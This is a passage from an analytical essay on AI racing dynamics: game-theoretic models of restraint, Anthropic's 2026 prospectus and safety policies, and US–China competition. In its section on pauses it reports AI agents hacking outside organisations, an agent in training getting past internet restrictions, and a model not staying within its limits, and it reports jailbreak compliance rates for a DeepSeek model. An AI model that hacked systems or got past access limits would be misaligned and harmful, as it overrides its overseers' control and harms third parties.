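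At a discount rate of 20% a year, a lag of 0.61 would be about nine years, but the example's profits would then grow slowly, by about 13% a year when one firm races and the other stands still. A market where companies gain quickly, mostly at each other's expense, leaves much less time to detect cheating. Suppose α is 2 a year, β is 1.9 and r is 0.2, with g still at 1/2 and a hazard of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but only if cheating is detected within about 0.31 years, or less than four months. These figures are invented, but they show that the model supports no general claim about how long cheating could go undetected without undermining an agreement.

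Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a company and tracks its unreleased systems. Their assumption that hidden systems are harmless probably leads them to understate the case for this. If a system could cause a disaster during development, a long lag would hide the danger as well as the cheating.

### Whether openness calms a race

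Other models suggest that developers are safer when they know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, gives an example with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn from 0 to 2. The average chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, so a reckless winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut their precautions if they see that they are close. But a team that sees it is far behind may stop trying to catch up, and at lower enmity this benefit can outweigh the harm. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both. The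 risk is lowest, at 50%, when they know neither.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows how much the result depends on whether a narrow lead settles the race. Its model keeps the choice between safety and performance but adds luck. A state whose performance score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is about 2.718 and m is the race's decisiveness. When m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever the lead. As m grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

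For one set of parameter values with high enmity, knowing each other's capabilities leads states to take more risk when m is above 6 and less when it is below. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When luck matters more, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chances, even against a close rival. States that know neither side's capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

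Emery-Xu and colleagues write that early work on a new technology is probably less decisive than the final stage. If so, publishing capabilities would be safer early in an AI race than near its end. It would also be safer in an ongoing competition for customers than in a race to an ASI that would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

The paper's historical evidence for the danger of secrecy is thin. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the US force kept growing, to more than 1,000 by 1965, so the false belief explains only part of the build-up. The missile counts also provide little evidence about whether either side cut its safety precautions, which is what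 the model is about.

These models disagree with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mainly because they deal with a different kind of information. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the information is about how strong a rival is. Each side chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to the other's choice, so learning that a rival is close can only change how hard a state competes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms observe what their rivals do over time and can respond to a breach, so openness makes cheating less profitable. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect information to play a different role where agreements are possible.

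An agreement to slow down would benefit from information about conduct, such as whether a company has begun a training run it promised not to begin. Exact test scores would help less, and could intensify the race if the agreement collapsed. In practice, an inspector who learns about a company's conduct will often learn something about how its models perform, and vice versa.

Even getting news of a rival's conduct sooner can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that are already racing and cannot resume once they stop. Each learns after a random delay that the other has stopped. If both are sure that the other is rational, slow news is a mild problem in the paper's example. An endless race can sustain itself only if the average delay is more than 15 times the average time before a disaster would strike.

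Distrust is much more damaging. Suppose each firm fears that the other is a type that never stops, and puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If the average delay in learning that the other has stopped is longer than roughly 2.3 units, two rational firms can still stop together at an agreed moment. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow quickly. Improving monitoring only enough to reach the middle range can therefore leave both firms worse off than poor monitoring would. The exact range is specific to this example, but parties would be tempted to let the other side go first in any agreement that relied on each seeing the other comply.

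### Where the assumptions give way

Restraint is harder to sustain with more than two firms. In the model, only the most capable system creates danger, so one developer that races at the frontier can undo everyone else's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Racing to Ruin* that restraint can still hold among more than two firms if everyone sees each stop immediately and knows that the others are rational, because each firm that stops can count on the next to follow. But small doubts about each firm add up in a long chain. If a developer had nine rivals, each with an independent 95% chance of following, there would be a 63% chance that all nine followed. Slowing down also lets the firms behind catch up, which would increase the number whose cooperation matters.

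The two firms in the example also agree on the hazard and can see exactly how far capability is above safety. Real developers disagree about the danger, and there is no accepted measure of that distance for real AI systems. Pacing has to be in each developer's interest. In the example, a firm that estimated the effective hazard at 0.4 would race even if its rival estimated it at 0.9 and was ready to pace. The least worried developer at the frontier could therefore decide the outcome for all of them.

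In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But if researchers need more capable systems to study new dangers, or to help with the research itself, slowing capability would slow safety too. In the example, if pacing cut the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.25, it would still be worth 0.3636, more than the 0.3448 from racing. If safety progress stopped altogether, pacing would be worth only 0.3333, and the firms would race. Pacing could also speed up safety progress, since developers who no longer needed to race might move staff and computing power into safety research. The model does not show which effect is larger because its firms cannot invest in safety.

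The assumption that disaster ends both firms' profits does the most to make restraint attractive. If disasters struck at a rate of 0.9 but each took only a tenth of the firms' profits, the firms would respond as they would to a hazard of 0.09, which is far below the lower cutoff. Both would then race, even if every disaster did enormous harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be more willing to pace if they counted the public's losses as their own. The model therefore supports voluntary restraint when disasters would destroy the industry, but offers little support for it when the harms fall mainly on other people.

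In this model, fear of a shared disaster can restrain the leader because slowing down lowers the danger, at least until its rival catches up. Slowing down would achieve less if systems just behind the frontier were dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's work also adds to the danger, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions.

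Restraint also depends on whether the danger eventually passes. In the September model, it disappears once safety catches up. *Racing to Ruin* considers a danger that remains forever after the firms stop. If that danger is no longer growing, it will not make them stop, however severe it is, because stopping would not reduce it. A higher constant level of danger even prolongs racing, since firms that expect disaster anyway have less future profit to protect.

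## Commercial pressure inside AI companies

The firms in these models weigh profit against danger in a single calculation. In a real company, investors, customers, suppliers and staff all influence when an AI model is released, and outsiders seldom see how. Anthropic revealed some of this in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). US law required it to publish a prospectus telling investors what might harm the business, and the risks it listed included the cost of being more careful than its rivals.

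### Why releases are hard to postpone

The leading AI developer rarely stays ahead for long. In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that US developers are seldom more than a few months apart. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi judges that Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and had the best model again in September with Claude Opus 5.5.

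Customers move quickly to new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic earned more than 80% of one quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. That figure overstates how much revenue a new model adds, since many customers who switched to it would otherwise have kept paying for the old one, though they could also have gone to a competitor. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that many of its largest customers have no long contract. Prices are also falling, with OpenAI cutting its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July and Anthropic cutting the price of Opus by 20% in September.

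Rented computing power makes slow growth more dangerous. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to spending at least $417 billion on chips and servers, regardless of its sales. This equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, or about six at the third-quarter pace. Its contracts with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, and it goes to the owner of xAI, a competitor. Most of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, pay only for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that disappointing growth could increase the risk of default.

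By thezvi's account, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, so it could afford to delay a release by a few weeks. The founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so new shareholders cannot outvote them to speed up a release. The pressure comes from later years, when Anthropic can pay for the contracts only if its revenue keeps growing, and it expects new models to drive that growth.

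*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that limited funds had to cover it as well as computing power and expensive staff. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Gan's model of three racing labs starts from a similar figure, 5%, although Gan and Anthropic may not count the same things.

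Competition for staff adds to the cost. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors pay top engineers eight- or nine-figure sums. But employees who are hard to replace can also press for caution. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a rush towards superintelligence.

### What Anthropic told investors

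The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, has 93 pages of risk factors. Anthropic warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

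Companies routinely list many risks before they sell shares, so these passages show that Anthropic thinks it could lose business by being cautious, but not how much. Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, but that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems.

Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Rivals therefore have some reason to slow down together, but a much weaker one than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster ends the industry. The reason is especially weak if one company expects to lose less than the others.

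The most revealing part of Anthropic's prospectus may be its discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In thezvi's reading, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. In his public essays, Amodei singles out the same process as the one that most needs slowing. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, described the conflict in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that investors would be paying for a race towards more autonomous systems and that the company itself admits safety may not keep up.

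### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The best-known complaints about hurried testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that testers had days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

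Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources, and neither showed that a longer test would have stopped a release. Shorter testing is also weak evidence of reduced safety if software has taken over part of the work. However, automation helps less when testers do not yet know what to look for, and a company that has set its launch date has a strong reason to keep testing short.

In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

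The last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not prevent one. If two careful companies both had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of a careless third company, which would then in effect set the standard for all three.

A reasonable argument supports the clause when the danger is misuse. Once criminals can get the same help from a competitor's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and may drive honest customers to that competitor. The argument is weak when the danger is loss of control, because a rival training a system that might escape doesn't make OpenAI's system any less likely to escape.

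Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, such as one that would significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it had to use a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release, Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

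Because leads are short, Anthropic may seldom meet that condition. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take the greatest risks when they are closely matched, which is when the new policy requires the least of Anthropic. Anthropic can argue that stopping alone in a close race would give the lead to a less careful developer. This is plausible if the next developer is less careful, but every developer can make the same argument about its competitors.

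Four months later, Anthropic said it would support a pause if well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" agreed to "stop under the same conditions", as Fortune (2026) reported. The software blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because a single refusal would release Anthropic from it. A promise with such a demanding condition is little evidence of what the company would give up.

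### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures. On 21 July the company announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

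The speed of that release suggests that the August pause delayed OpenAI little, although nobody outside the company knows when GPT-6 Astra would otherwise have come out. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and went further than it had in August, saying it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools.

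Eight days later OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

Shelving a finished model costs a company more than pausing a training run, because the company has already paid for the training and now forgoes the sales. OpenAI also acted on a test before release, which showed some foresight, although two months of incidents had made another failure much more embarrassing. The interruption was short, and OpenAI had released another flagship model by 18 November.

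Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. It suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If companies pause only after incidents, they have to look for incidents first, and they have a commercial reason to keep quiet about any they find.

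Competition may not explain all these failures. Anthropic and Meta both traced break-ins to configuration errors that had left a test connected to the internet, and a company without competitors could make the same mistake. Haste may have made such errors more likely, but the public accounts do not establish this.

### Delays without an incident

Anthropic offers better evidence that a developer can hold back before something goes wrong. In February 2025 its safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the release, even though competitors were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

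A week's delay had made little difference, but Anthropic held back a later model, Claude Mythos, from February to June 2026 because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue, which grew by 145% in the second quarter even though Mythos was unreleased for most of it. Customers were using other Claude models, including Opus 4.7. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, but thezvi blames this mainly on weaker models and stronger competition. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but the figures show that a developer can withhold its best model for four months and still grow very quickly.

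Withholding a model from customers also does not stop its developer from using it to build the next one. Delaying training slows development more directly. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay.

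Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months. As a rough upper estimate, if the delay pushed all of Anthropic's growth back by six weeks and revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, the company would at any later date be earning about 16% less than it would have otherwise. The true loss is probably well below that, because existing models keep selling and growth does not depend on one training run. Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up part of the lost time.

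Anthropic used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from work on capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. They make up a few per cent of a workforce of about 5,300, but if the moves are permanent, they may affect the company's speed for longer than the delay does.

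Some of the benefit goes to Anthropic. In the prospectus, it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it said was to protect the trained model and its intellectual property from theft. A stolen model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it would also help a competitor catch up, so spending six weeks on improving security is partly a way to keep a lead.

Anthropic kept releasing products after Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic said the slowdown should apply to future models able to automate AI research completely. That position is consistent with releasing Opus 5.5, but it also means the company asked for restraint mainly on models it did not yet have available to sell. However, Reuters reports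 that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of some newer frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so even if the new model doubled the speed of research, a two-week wait would set the company back by only one week. The wait may be more useful for inspection than for slowing research, since it gives people time to study a new model before using it to develop its successor.

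The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. Safety research is exempt during the 14 days, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety rather than capabilities. The blog still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle check the rest.

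Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is poor evidence that the market rewards restraint. Anthropic had disclosed a delay in October, so this part of the essay was not entirely new to investors. Funds that track MSCI's global share indexes also had to buy the stock that day, because MSCI was adding it at the close of trading.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company should compete at the frontier. One reason they give is that safety research requires work on the most advanced models, a view described in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023). Another is that such a company can influence its competitors through what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market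 forces push others to copy it.

Hiring is Amodei's main example. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers can have a similar effect. In 2025 he argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The argument is most convincing for failures that hurt the customer directly.

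A recent case that fits the argument is Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators in September, which OpenAI then matched. Public alarm over the summer's incidents may have moved both companies, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. In a reply to Amodei's second essay, thezvi praises both commitments but says neither company has given its evaluators the full access of an employee.

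Amodei admits that although a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices more strongly, its lead also speeds up the field. thezvi considers this the central problem. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic leads others to race too, and he thinks its safety standards are still far too low to justify that. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still have some of this influence on its rivals' practices, which means Anthropic could give up the lead and keep part of the benefit.

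The disagreement depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back and how much the field would slow, and Amodei estimates neither. His evidence about influence consists of recollections from a company that has good reason to think well of its own example. The evidence for acceleration is also indirect. According to Dagens PS, Reuters described Opus 5.5 as a response to the success of GPT-6 Astra. Each such response gives the rival developer a reason to release something better. Anthropic had also raised $141 billion by the end of June. Without Anthropic, some of that money would probably have gone to other developers, and some might never have gone into AI.

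Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. The long hold on Mythos is evidence against the strongest version of this charge. However, it is not enough to support the argument for a race to the top, which requires competitors to follow, because a company can make a sacrifice that no competitor copies.

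Competitors have most reason to copy practices that help them hire or sell without slowing them down much. They have less reason to copy a delay in training, because each gains time on the delayed company by continuing. OpenAI answered Amodei's November essay within hours by calling for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but it set no numerical threshold or timetable. It also asked the whole industry to agree on safety standards, arguing that a more careful company would otherwise lose to those that ignored the risks. Amodei, too, now wants a law, because he does not expect every developer to follow voluntary measures.

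## Rivalry between the United States and China

A US law could slow Anthropic and OpenAI together, but it would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Opponents of a slowdown conclude that the United States must keep racing. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever gets it first a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. China is after the same prize.
3. An American slowdown would hand it to China.
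4. Losing to China is more dangerous than any accident that haste might cause.

### Official positions and Anthropic's case

President Trump has summed up the argument as "whoever wins AI wins". Under his AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI also has to assess "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition. Bessent regards the American lead as a safety measure, and therefore sees slowing down as the dangerous choice.

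China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing stresses cooperation in its diplomacy, through the dialogue it agreed with Washington in September 2026 and a new international AI organisation of its own. The state newspaper *Global Times* has reported suspicion that the United States wants to contain China, but this is only indirect evidence of how China's leaders see an American slowdown.

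Four months before Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic made a detailed case for staying ahead of China. Its *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic fears that AI will let authoritarian governments watch and repress people without human enforcers. It also expects that a close race would lead companies to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with China but thinks they will go best when the American lead is large.

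Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is fairly strong. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the measures it proposes, because they would weaken cheaper competitors. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that low-cost Chinese models were catching up with American ones in users.

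A large US lead over China would make it easier to slow down for safety, as Amodei now wants. But in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing. If the United States used its lead to slow down, the lead would shrink unless China slowed down too.

### How decisive the prize is, and whether China wants it

Anthropic cites Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that a lead in AI could give a decisive advantage. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. A government that had such a model first could attack its rivals before they fixed similar bugs. A lead could also grow by itself if AI systems did more of the research on their successors.

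The Firefox figures also show how much defenders gain from such a model. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expects a continuing contest. In such a contest, a country that fell behind would be harmed but could catch up. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. A threatened rival might also sabotage the leading project before it was finished. An advantage would last only if recursive self-improvement widened the lead faster than copying and theft narrowed it, which nobody has yet observed.

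China wants advanced AI. Its government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), with more than $53 billion of investment, but that is a company's plan. The state's AI+ Initiative focuses on spreading AI through the economy and on robots. If the government mainly wants useful AI in factories and offices, it is not racing to build ASI, though it could start if it came to believe that ASI was near.

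Anthropic replies that wide adoption of slightly weaker models could still give China the advantage. That is plausible, but it weakens the case against slowing down, because if adoption decides who leads, the United States could delay its most advanced models and compete by getting more use out of existing ones.

### How far behind China is

How much the United States would concede to China by slowing down depends on how far ahead its models are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks that covered cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

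The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat smaller gap in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities.

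Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Five days later the British and American institutes published a joint test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

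Other reports describe a gap of a few per cent. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3% in October, on a benchmark where the best scores were 83.4 for Anthropic and 81.1 for DeepSeek. Seven weeks later, on the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored 28% lower than the best American one. The percentage depends heavily on how hard the test is, because good models all score near the top of an easy one.

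Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in months is more useful for policy because it estimates how soon China would have a given capability. The estimate is still approximate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models are released at intervals and their scores rarely match, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above or below it, or fit a curve. Epoch AI also gives a gap of four months since January 2026, but that figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of where their developers are based.

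On these measurements, China was roughly four to eight months behind in mid-2026. If every American developer joined a six-week delay like Anthropic's and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. A year's delay would use up all of it. Chinese developers might slow down too, though, because they learn a good deal from American work, as ChinaTalk's estimates suggest. The fear of losing the lead through a one-sided pause is therefore reasonable if the pause is long, but much less so if it is short.

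### Whether race talk creates the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. This language can discourage the discussion needed for safe development and convince each country that the other is rushing, which gives both a reason to rush. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too, that belief is enough to make both race.

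The reaction to Kimi K3 fits their account. A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought the United States had lost its lead, and might have opposed any delay for that reason. But much of the rivalry would remain even with better language. Anthropic has reservations about the word "race" but still wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead. Chinese spending on chips and American restrictions on selling them also give each government evidence of the other's intentions, whatever words people use.

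### Export controls as a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and prompt it to respond. American controls on advanced chips are an example. The United States tightened them in 2022, partly to keep the Chinese military from using the chips in new weapons. Anthropic says the controls also give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI before China has the same capabilities.

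The same policy looks different to Chinese officials. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, American companies make a breakthrough in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs the world economy, and the United States uses its "overwhelming AI advantage" to deter China and press it on trade. Chinese officials cannot check whether the United States would use the extra time for safety or for weapons, and a president who sincerely intended to use it for safety could not bind the next president to do the same.

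China's responses then alarm Washington. Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, and US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. By November 2026 the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Zhipu had postponed releases as a result. It said the gap could reach nine months if measures against distillation also took effect.

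China's drive to make its own chips predates US export controls. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main industrial programmes years earlier. The drive is still far from succeeding, as one analysis expects Huawei to produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The controls may therefore have done little to weaken the US lead in hardware, while adding to Chinese distrust.

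It is hard to say how long the export controls have delayed Chinese developers. In mid-2026 those developers were no further behind their American rivals than they had been on average over the previous three years, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks their progress casts doubt on the controls' effectiveness. Anthropic attributes that progress to loopholes and distillation, and it cites Chinese executives who name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. Both accounts can be true, because China might have caught up without the controls.

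Time gained this way helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety. Offering to relax some controls in return for limits that both sides could inspect would be better evidence of that intent than declaring it. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain.

### When a moratorium is in both countries' interest

People who put the danger of losing above the danger of an accident are comparing two very uncertain evils. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad an accident would have to be before two self-interested states preferred a moratorium on ASI. In their model each state either races or pauses. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe for both with a probability of 15%, while a state that pauses and wins does so safely. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, as if it had gained 0.15 in capability. Four parameters determine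 the result:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ, capability gap | How far the leader is ahead, from 0 (level) upwards |
| W, winner's advantage | How much better winning is than losing safely, from 0 to 1 |
| C, cost of uncontrolled ASI | How bad a catastrophe is, where a safe win is worth 1 |
| σ, technological uncertainty | How easily the weaker side can win |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If two states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning when both pause or both race, and a racer beats a pausing rival 82% of the time. When C = 3, a state that races against a pausing rival has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

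| Payoff to one state | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When the cost C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, it is a stag hunt, and a state should pause if it is more than about 48% sure that the other will pause. When C is 5, that threshold falls to 20%. When C is 10, each state pauses even if its rival races.

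Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. If the gap is wide enough there is also a fourth, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With W and σ unchanged, their formulas give these ranges for C:

| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
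| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

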